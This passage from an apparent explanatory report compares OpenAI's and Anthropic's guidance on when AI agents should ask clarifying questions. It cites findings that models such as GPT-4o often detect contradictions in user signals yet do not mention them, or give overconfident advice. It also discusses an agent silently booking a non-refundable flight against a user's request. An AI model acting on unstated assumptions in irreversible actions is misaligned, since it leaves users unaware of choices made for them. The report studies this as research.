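The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intentions and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It separately recommends limiting mistakes in carrying out a task through measures such as controlling side effects and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

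The advice on assumptions predates the current Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier edition, describes clarifying assumptions and uncertain details as part of helping users make their own decisions. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rule from an earlier edition as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The list labels this rule a guideline but puts others, such as not lying, at user level.

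Anthropic's framework for trustworthy agents puts more weight on the type of action than OpenAI's advice, which starts with the assistant's assumptions. Under Anthropic's framework, an agent may need approval even when it is sure what the user wants. Both approaches favour checking with Alice before buying a non-refundable flight, because the choice depends on an assumption about time and money and the purchase is hard to undo. They could differ if her signals all agreed. The assistant would then have little reason to ask about her preferences, but a rule requiring approval for payments would still apply.

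The phrase "as appropriate" in OpenAI's guidance leaves the hardest judgement, when to ask, to the model. A low rate of questions therefore doesn't show that a model is breaking the guidance, especially when it can state its assumption and let the user correct the result. If the model neither asks nor states its assumption, that is harder to reconcile with the advice to state assumptions. He and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so their results don't show whether models follow the October 2025 edition of the guidance.

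### A failure to notice or a failure to ask?

Most of the models in the table above can detect contradictions in plain text, so inability isn't the main reason they fail to mention them. GPT-4o found 85% of conflicts when asked to look for them but mentioned only 2% when it wasn't. It may have noticed the contradictions while writing and not mentioned them, or it may never have checked because nobody asked it to. Results from the guiding prompt don't show which explanation is right, because the prompt told the models both to look for conflicts and to ask about them. Researchers could test the two instructions separately. If telling a model only to check for conflicts made it ask much more often, the original problem was probably a failure to check.

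TANGLE provides better evidence that noticing a conflict isn't enough. The models it tested described specific conflicts in their replies without being told to look for them, then gave overconfident advice or asked poor questions. When all the memories are available, models mainly struggle to decide what to do about a conflict they have already described. When a memory system has dropped one of the signals, the model can't notice the conflict.

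When an agent books the $1 flight without comment, its tool call doesn't show whether it overlooked Alice's request or considered it and decided against it. Models don't always stay silent in practice. Claude Code stops to ask its users for clarification more often than they interrupt it. But Alice's position differs from that of programmers who watch an agent work, because she may find out about the conflict only when she reads her ticket.
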